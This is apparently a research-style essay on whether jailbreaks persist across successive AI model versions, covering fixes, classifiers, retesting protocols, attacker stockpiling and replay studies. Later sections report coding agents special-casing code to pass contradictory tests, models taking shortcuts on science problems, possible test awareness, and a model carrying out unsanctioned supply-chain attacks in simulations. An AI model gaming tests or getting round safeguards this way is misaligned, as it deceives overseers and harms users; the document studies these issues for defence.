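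The assumption is weakest for a common kind of successor, one that keeps the base model but has new refusal training. During Angell's talk, a listener pointed out that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell answered that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is more impressive, but accepted that someone could construct a counterexample. A successor with new refusal training may come close to being one. Chang and colleagues found that new safety data can greatly change which jailbreaks work even when the pretraining run stays the same. Similarity on harmless prompts could remain high after such a change, whether or not the new training had stopped a particular jailbreak.

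Developers would probably learn more about how strongly each prompt triggers refusal by measuring similarity on harmful and borderline requests instead of harmless ones. But to measure this for an old jailbreak, they have to run it on the successor, and reading the reply then takes little extra effort. Harmless prompts are more useful earlier, for instance when a successor has not finished its safety training and developers would learn little about the final product by attacking it. At that stage, high similarity can help them decide which old jailbreaks to train against and retest first.

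## How fixing a discovered jailbreak changes the prediction

Suppose a tester finds two equally effective jailbreaks on version N, reports one to the developer and keeps the other private. The reported one is less likely to work on version N+1, because the developer will probably try to block it. To predict whether a jailbreak the developer knows about will still work, a tester has to predict how the developer will respond to it and how attackers will respond to the fix.

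### Interventions that change the system

Steel discusses a similar problem in public policy. He calls an intervention *structure-altering* if it changes the causal relationships its planners relied on. As Trott explains, such an intervention can have unexpected results even if the planners correctly understood the system as it was before they intervened.

Steel's example is a government irrigation project in Malaysia that let villagers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, both poor labourers and large landowners were better off. But the landowners now had to harvest one crop quickly to make room for the next, and they found that renting combine harvesters worked better than hiring people. This hurt the labourers' wages. It also weakened customs, such as feasts and harvest bonuses, that wealthy farmers had used to secure future workers. *Weapons of the weak*, Scott's study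 behind the example, describes a community of 70 households in which the new farming methods eliminated two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers. Someone who had correctly observed that bigger harvests meant more work for labourers could still have badly misjudged the project.

Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. As Russo (2009) summarises it in *Comparative process tracing*, a model of the economy may make good short-term forecasts but fail to predict the effects of a new policy, because people respond to the policy by changing how they make decisions.

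Fixing a jailbreak can change both the model and attackers' behaviour. A success rate measured on version N may not apply after the developer gives the model new safety training, and attackers then look for a way around the fix. For example, a tester might correctly predict that a cipher will stop working but wrongly predict fewer successful attacks if attackers switch to personas.

Predictions would be easier if every fix were *modular*, meaning that it changed one part of a mechanism and left the rest alone. In a master's thesis on economic policy, den Ottolander treats the lack of modularity as a serious obstacle to extrapolation. Adding a separate classifier is fairly modular because it doesn't require changing the model's weights. Safety training is less modular because the same weights handle harmful and harmless requests.

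### Three kinds of fix

The table gives the results to expect from three common fixes if each works as intended.

| Fix | Reported prompt | Paraphrases | Wider technique | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the reported prompts | Fails | Some still work | Mostly still works | The abilities the attack uses, and probably the general weakness |
| Broader safety training | Fails | Mostly fail | Works less often, at least in forms close to the training examples | The abilities the attack uses, and weaknesses the training didn't cover |
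| A new safeguard classifier | Blocked | Mostly blocked, if the classifier trained on enough variants | Blocked where the classifier can recognise the attack or the harmful content | Everything in the model's weights, including the cause of the failure |

If a developer trains a model to refuse a handful of reported prompts, the model may learn to refuse a distinctive phrase in them without getting better at recognising the harm. Broader training is meant to prevent this. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the same request in plain words. The training data pairs 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions of them, and the test uses 100 different requests in the same format. A good result on that test means the training carries over to new requests,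 but not necessarily to new kinds of jailbreak. The method also relies on the model's existing refusals, so it can't help with a request that the model already answers when asked plainly.

How widely a fix works depends a good deal on how many variants of the jailbreak the developer trains on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six kinds of attack on three models. They had a language model write 1,000 similar attempts from as little as one successful example of each kind, then trained an input classifier on these attempts. The classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions, such as a cipher with a different encoding, by 93.6%. Filters that matched patterns in the text also did well against the original kinds of attack, but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones. Writing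 more variants of each example improved the defence greatly, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

A classifier can stop an attack without making the model behind it more resistant. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-teamers' prompts on several versions of one system. A helpful-only model gave a sufficiently detailed answer only about 16% of the time, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. Training the model to be harmless lowered the rate only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well brought it to 0.5%. If a developer used the model trained to be harmless in a product without the classifiers, most of the attacks that had worked on the helpful-only version would probably work again.

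Sharma and colleagues also built 5,681 jailbreak attempts using methods left out of the classifiers' training. An improved version of the system blocked more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This is good evidence that a classifier can stop attacks it hasn't seen, although the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may have slightly inflated the result.

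Human attackers submitted 113 reports against the earlier prototype, but none contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gave. Established universal techniques, which work on unguarded models even when the request is openly harmful, were "notably absent" from the successful attacks. The best reports mostly reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or drew out very long replies that scored points with the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target a system's weakest component, here the grading. The prototype was also too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. The improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the red-teamers hadn't attacked that version.

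### Testing whether the cause is gone

When a reported prompt fails on the successor, the developer may have removed the cause or may have only taught the model to refuse that prompt. Suppose a tester thinks these are equally likely, and expects the prompt to fail 99% of the time if the cause is gone and 95% of the time if the model only learned to refuse that prompt. One failure should then raise the tester's confidence that the cause is gone only from 50% to 51%.

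Variants the developer has never seen are much more informative. Suppose each of ten new variants would work 2% of the time if the cause were gone and 40% of the time if the fix were narrow. If all ten fail, the tester can be more than 99% confident that the cause is gone. But this calculation assumes the variants are independent. Ten nearly identical paraphrases would provide little more evidence than one.

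Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this kind in *PatchBench*. They collected 400 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from eight open models, 50 for each model. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless neighbours. Half of the neighbours had the same structure as the original prompt, and half had the same alarming words.

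They used the test on four models to compare four repair methods that strengthen refusal by adjusting a model's activations as it runs. Before the repairs, the models already refused between 18% and 40% of the original prompts and harmful variants combined. A tester who tried the variants only after a fix could easily have credited those refusals to it. After the repairs, the models refused between 59% and 96%. Stopping only the original prompts would have added at most five percentage points, so the repairs affected the variants too.

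Some of the repairs also made the models refuse harmless requests. On a Gemma model, one method raised refusals of the harmful prompts from 18% to 87%, but it cut the share of harmless neighbouring prompts the model answered from 99% to 28%. A general knowledge test can miss this damage. On a Llama model, another method lowered the score on such a test by only 0.07 percentage points but lowered the share of harmless neighbouring prompts answered by 26 points. A fix like this may not last, because users will complain about the refusals and the developer may loosen the fix in the next version.

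Canesse and colleagues' harmful variants mostly change the wording of a request, so they don't test the wider technique. A tester who wanted to cover that as well could proceed as follows:

1. Before reporting the jailbreak, write rewordings of the prompt, versions of the template with other requests, and new examples of the same technique.
2. Select the ones that work on version N, then run them again to get success rates that aren't inflated by luck.
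3. Send the developer a random half of them, along with a description of the technique, and hold back the rest.
4. Run both halves on version N+1, together with harmless requests that resemble them.
5. If the developer allows it, repeat the test with the safeguard classifiers switched off.

If only the held-back half still works, the developer has probably patched little beyond the reported prompts. If both halves fail and the model still answers the harmless requests, the fix probably covers the technique, at least in the forms tested. If the attacks fail with the classifiers on but work with them off, the weakness is still in the model. Even if none of 20 independent held-back variants works, as many as 14% of all such variants could still work, at 95% confidence.

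### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

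The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

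The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases", and in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

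In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) calls the July product a new version of Fable 5. The system is new, but the change Anthropic describes is to a classifier, not to the model's weights. If the Amazon technique fails on the July product, that is evidence that the classifier works, but the model behind it may still respond as it did in June. Anthropic wants Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities for its partners, so the ability itself wasn't a fault to remove.

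The 99% figure covers one technique, so it doesn't predict how well other ways of getting the same help would work. It also depends on what counts as success. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who is blocked from getting an answer from Fable 5 might therefore still get a similar one from Opus 4.8.

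Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, and plans to refine it. A later version that lets more of these requests through might also let the old technique through, even if the model itself hasn't changed. If Anthropic used the July classifier with a new model, the technique would probably stay blocked, whatever the new model had learned.

After the suspension, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Their proposal has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. None of the criteria covers how long the jailbreak is likely to keep working, although that could matter a great deal to an attacker.

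### When attackers save a jailbreak for later

An attacker with a private jailbreak can use it now or save it for a more capable model. Waiting could make it more valuable, but it might stop working in the meantime. dlscience, in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, describes this choice with a simple model:

U(Δ) = (1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h)

Here Δ is how many months the attacker waits, and U is the expected value of the jailbreak, where using it immediately is worth 1. The doubling time of AI capabilities is τ. Each doubling adds one unit of value, so a jailbreak that still works is worth 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. The jailbreak's half-life is h, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half. The best time to wait is:

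Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. With that figure, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Chance it still works then | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
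| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |

The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that a jailbreak's chance of surviving falls smoothly, but a new release may stop it working overnight. It also assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak only once, but a careful attacker might use it a few times now and save it for later as well. The value of misuse could level off or grow faster than the model assumes. dlscience thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

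Developers' defences also affect whether an attacker uses a jailbreak now or saves it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, so using a jailbreak on Fable risks revealing it, which is a reason to save it. If developers respond to reports with narrow patches, an attacker with a private variant loses little when someone else reports a similar attack. Broad fixes could stop the private variant too, which shortens its expected life and gives the attacker more reason to use it soon.

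If attackers keep private the jailbreaks they expect to last, the public ones will be an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 50 jailbreaks are durable, with an 80% chance of working on the next model, and 50 are fragile, with a 20% chance. Attackers keep 40 of the durable ones and 10 of the fragile ones private. Of the 50 public jailbreaks, 16 should work on the next model, or 32%. Of the 50 private ones, 34 should work, or 68%. A tester who looked only at public jailbreaks would badly underestimate how many private ones will work on the next model. Developers widen the gap by fixing the jailbreaks they know about.

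Public collections can also be biased the other way, because researchers like to publish attacks that work on many models, and these may last longer than average. A developer's own red team has no reason to save its best attacks, so its records avoid the bias from stockpiling. But those records may lack the kinds of attack that more skilled outsiders are holding back.

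## What happened across released model versions

Testers can correct for a biased list of jailbreaks by recording what happens to each one when a new model comes out. A few have done this with released models, either by replaying old attacks or by running new ones.

### Replaying old attacks on Gemma

Mitra used both methods on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. For each generation, Mitra ran an automated search for varied, effective attacks, using a public set of 400 harmful behaviours. Mitra then replayed each generation's stored attacks on the other generations.

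Fresh attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Replayed attacks succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time overall, and 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4. Gemma 4 is the newest of the four models, so all the attacks replayed on it were found on older ones. A tester who only replayed those attacks would have measured a success rate less than a quarter of the one from fresh attacks.

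These numbers come from the study's November 2026 revision. The first version's transfer figures were far higher because Mitra still counted harmless replies as successes. That rule inflated the fresh-attack rates by only two to three times.

The replay rate doesn't measure the share of working jailbreaks that carried over, because some of the stored attacks may never have worked on the model they were stored for. The search gave partial credit for relevant replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, so it probably stored many attacks that never drew a harmful reply. If 33.7% of the attacks stored for Gemma 3 drew harmful replies from Gemma 3, and 2.8% of all those stored attacks drew them from Gemma 4, then at most about 8% of the working jailbreaks carried over.

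Even 8% is far below the 59% that Chang and colleagues measured between research models with different pretraining runs and data recipes. Three differences would tend to raise their figure. Their models all had the same safety training, while Google probably revised Gemma's between generations. Chang and colleagues also started from prompts that worked at least nine times in ten, and they counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success.

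Mitra ran the search three times on each generation, with different random seeds. Every run on Gemma 3 scored higher than every run on Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. If Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 were equally vulnerable, all three Gemma 3 runs would still score higher than all three Gemma 2 runs one time in 20, so Mitra treats the ordering as directional evidence and doesn't claim statistical significance. The Gemma 2 runs had a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, so the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 could easily be noise.

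The harmfulness labels are also uncertain. Mitra used a small model to label replies as harmful, and a larger model confirmed 74% of those labels. If that share held for every generation, the rates would fall to about 14%, 25% and 9% for Gemma 2, 3 and 4, and their order would not change. But overall agreement between the two judges was weak, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the larger model might have produced quite different rates. The models also range from 7 billion to 31 billion weights, which makes it hard to separate the effect of generation from that of size.

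Success rates for individual subjects changed much more than the overall rate. Cybercrime requests succeeded 47% to 83% of the time on the first three generations and 2% on Gemma 4. Misinformation requests succeeded 17% of the time on Gemma 2, 80% on Gemma 3 and 53% on Gemma 4. A tester with only cybercrime jailbreaks would therefore have concluded that Google had nearly solved the problem.

Evidence from other model lines is thinner and less consistent. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack that had become much weaker on GPT-5.6 Sol after disclosure but still sometimes worked, while several older attacks failed or never got past the service's filters. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on earlier versions of xAI's Grok often worked on later ones with minimal adaptation, but it doesn't measure this systematically. That adaptation could explain much of the contrast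 with Gemma, since Mitra replayed the attacks unchanged.

### Fresh attacks on three Claude models

The red-team study of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 tried adaptive search and one-shot persuasion on each model with the same 7,826 harmful requests. The testers counted an attack as successful when at least four of five judges ruled the reply harmful. Because the study used only fresh attacks, its results show how the two techniques fared on successive releases, but not whether any particular prompt still worked.

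| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both techniques together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, when the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, when the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Opus 4.8 belongs to a different product line, so only Fable 5.1 strictly counts as a successor to Fable 5. The combined success rate tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

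Much of Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search came from not replying. When the testers excluded empty replies, adaptive search broke the three models at similar rates, but the success rates for persuasion still differed by more than a factor of ten. This adjustment isn't entirely fair, because each model left a different set of prompts unanswered. If Fable 5 didn't reply to the most obviously harmful requests and Opus 4.8 did, the rates in the last two rows are based on different mixtures of requests. A tester could avoid this by comparing only the prompts that all three models answered.

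The models' weak points also differed. Attempts involving phishing or ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus 4.8, but close to zero on both Fable models. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5.1 was safer than Fable 5 in one important area, child safety, where adaptive search succeeded on 5.5% of requests, compared with 10.2% for Fable 5.

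Fixed templates and encodings, which don't adapt to the model's replies, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The testers didn't try them on Fable 5.1. Their low success rate on Fable 5 doesn't establish that they would still fail on Fable 5.1, because persuasion had also been close to zero on Fable 5.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many of the five judges must agree that a reply is harmful. If one or two are enough, jailbreaks succeed more often on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest success rate at every threshold. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1's rate is five times Fable 5's.

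The most serious confound is that the testers used different attackers. They used one open-weight Qwen model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one to attack Fable 5.1. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. A formula that Panfilov and colleagues fitted gives a rough estimate of the improvement needed to explain the results. If the old attacker scored 62% on their test of general ability, the new one would need about 70% to explain the whole rise in adaptive search's success rate, but about 90% to explain the whole rise in persuasion's. One attacker can't have improved by both amounts, although the formula is based on other attack methods and may not fit these.

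The testers make a similar argument, adding that a stronger attacker shouldn't have made child-safety attacks less successful. They are more confident in the direction of the change than in its size. Rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but they haven't done so. They also didn't model the filters and monitoring around the commercial products, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed against the full system.

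### Tests by governments and developers

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. The experts were looking for universal jailbreaks and found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

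These are fresh attacks, and the time they take to develop is a useful measure because safeguards can improve a lot while the success rate stays at 100%. But the time also depends on the experts' experience. Experts who have spent six months breaking models should break the next one faster, which would make the true improvement larger than 40-fold. On the other hand, a new kind of safeguard might take a long time to defeat the first time and less time after that, once the experts know how.

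AISI also tested successive OpenAI models before release. On GPT-5.5, its experts found one jailbreak that worked for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On GPT-5.6, they found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's findings. The experts had extensive inside access that ordinary attackers lack. The same kind of failure recurred, but these results don't show that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak itself worked on GPT-5.6.

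Developers replay reported jailbreaks mainly to check their own fixes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, adding a mitigation and then testing the jailbreak again. This retest checks the fix but doesn't predict whether the jailbreak will work on the next model.

The card's closest equivalent to a long-run replay is a set of difficult conversations that OpenAI has put to several models. OpenAI built the set around examples from real use that its existing models were handling badly, which are not necessarily jailbreaks. It runs them without the safeguards around the model. The table gives the share of unsafe replies in five of the eight categories.

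| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 19.2% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.4% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Gore | 20.0% | 12.3% | 16.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

Hateful replies almost disappeared over five versions, while gory ones became more common. Three models in a row gave no unsafe replies to the extremism prompts, but then GPT-5.5 did, which is a reason not to retire old tests. The test sets are probably small, however. OpenAI's gore scores are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests a set of 65 prompts, so the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would be six more unsafe replies. OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 similar to its predecessors in every category except gore.

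GPT-6 Astra shows a much larger change. It refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the difference to new training techniques. If both models faced the same requests, Sol failed to refuse 41% of them and Astra 8.5%, so at most about a fifth of Sol's failures carried over to Astra.

This comparison covers the models' own refusals, without the classifiers around them. It would be more informative if we knew whether the new training used attacks like those in the evaluation, since narrow training could produce the same result. OpenAI also cites internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that Astra is more robust, which makes a purely narrow fix less likely.

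Although Astra was more resistant to jailbreaks, AISI reported in September 2026 that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks compromise software that other people rely on.

### Prompts, techniques and overall robustness

The evidence is weakest for specific prompts, even though they are the easiest to replay. Mitra's study is the only one of these that systematically replays jailbreaks. It suggests that an attack found by automated search will usually fail on the next generation of models if it isn't modified. Such attacks are tuned to one model, so the result may not hold for a persuasive story that a person wrote.

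Techniques last longer. Adaptive search worked on all three Claude models, and AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But the success rate of a technique that still works can change enormously, as it did for persuasion between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Robustness has improved in some model lines, but not steadily. Which models look robust also depends on what the tester is looking for. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. The red-team study of the Claude models found 620 harmful replies from Fable 5. These results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while the red team counted individual harmful replies on ten broad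 subjects.

Something besides the model may have affected nearly every comparison:

| Comparison | Method | What else could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma generations | Replay and fresh attack | Model size, and judges that disagree |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Fresh attack | A newer attacker, and different shares of empty replies |
| AISI's two models, six months apart | Fresh attack | What the experts had learned in between |
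| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | Same difficult conversations | Small numbers, and cases chosen because existing models did badly |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Same set of evaluations | Possible training on similar attacks |

Developers also change several things at once, so none of these comparisons can separate the effect of a new pretraining run from that of new safety training. Chang and colleagues could separate the two in their research models. A fall in the success rate after a release is good evidence that some change helped, but it doesn't show whether the next release will include that change.

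### Cheating on coding tasks

Other kinds of failure are easier to follow across versions, because testers can give every model the same task and don't need an attacker. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) did this with 44 versions from six model families. Each version worked as a coding agent on 20 simple programming tasks, under three levels of pressure. In every task, four automatic tests agreed with the written instructions and a fifth contradicted them. For example, one task asked for a function that recognises palindromes, but the fifth test required the function to reject a well-known palindrome. An agent could pass all five tests only by breaking the rules, usually by writing a special case into its code.

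The agents cheated in 64% of attempts. The model version explained 44% of the variation, while the task and the pressure together explained only 5%. In some model families, the rate changed abruptly between versions. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of attempts and the next Claude model, Opus 5, in 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97%, GPT-6 Sol in 57%, and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. The rate for Moonshot AI's Kimi stayed between 78% and 95% across all six versions.

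Ozer and colleagues also tested how well one version's cheating rate predicts the next version's. When they predicted that each version would cheat as often as its predecessor, the average error was 18.3 percentage points. The error was 24.4 points when they used the average rate of the other versions in the family, and 27.9 points when they used the average of all versions. The predecessor's advantage over the family average could be due to chance.

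The error varied widely around its average. In 31 of the 38 steps from one version to the next, the rate changed by less than 30 points. In the other seven it changed by between 37 and 78 points, falling five times and rising twice. The predecessor's rate therefore predicted its successor's tolerably well most of the time, but very badly when something important had changed, which is when a forecast would have been most useful.

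The agents that stopped cheating no longer went on to satisfy the fifth test, but their ability to do the task hadn't changed. Their code passed the four legitimate tests in about 98% of honest attempts and 99% of dishonest ones. Ozer and colleagues suspect that developers began training against this behaviour at about the same time, since most of the large drops came after July 2026. Newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested, in which case they might still cheat in ordinary use. Some of the steps between versions also compare models of different sizes, such as Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

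### Shortcuts on science problems

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied a related failure, in which a model reaches an answer by guessing or searching instead of working it out. They gave successive versions from three product lines the same 289 difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had a model from outside each line judge that line's solutions.

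| Product line | Share of solutions that used a shortcut, oldest version to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

After two successive improvements in Claude Opus, Opus 4.8 took shortcuts far more often than Opus 4.7 and got fewer answers right. The reversal appeared with every judge that Ren and colleagues tried, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one judge. The rates are comparable only within a line, because the judges differ in strictness.

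Failures that look alike can also move in opposite directions. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, shortcuts on science problems fell from 50% to 35%, while cheating in the coding tasks rose from 55% to 70%. The coding rates come from only 60 attempts per model, so the rise could be chance, but there is no sign that the two failures fell together. A developer who reduced one could not safely have assumed that the other had fallen too.

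### A diagnosis that stopped working

Knowing why version N fails should help more than knowing how often it fails. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, using AI agents on simulated security tasks. In the main task, an agent had to find a piece of information, complete a series of other steps, and then use the information to finish.

Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 early runs, seemingly because it had trouble finding information rather than remembering and reusing it. It found the information in only 6 runs and finished the task in 5 of those. Transcripts suggested that the agent often tried to log in to one service when it should have been exploring others.

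Shao and colleagues then tested this explanation by giving the agent, in matched runs of the same task, either a short hint about which services were which or an equally long message with no useful content. The hint raised the share of runs in which the agent found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%. Once it had the information, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always finished the task. This is strong evidence about the cause, and better evidence than testers have for most jailbreaks.

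They repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash with the same tasks, the same messages and an analysis plan fixed in advance. This time the hint made the search worse instead of better, and agents that found the information no longer reliably finished the task. Many failures now occurred at a later stage. A developer who applied the old diagnosis to the new model would have added the harmful hint and left the later failures unaddressed.
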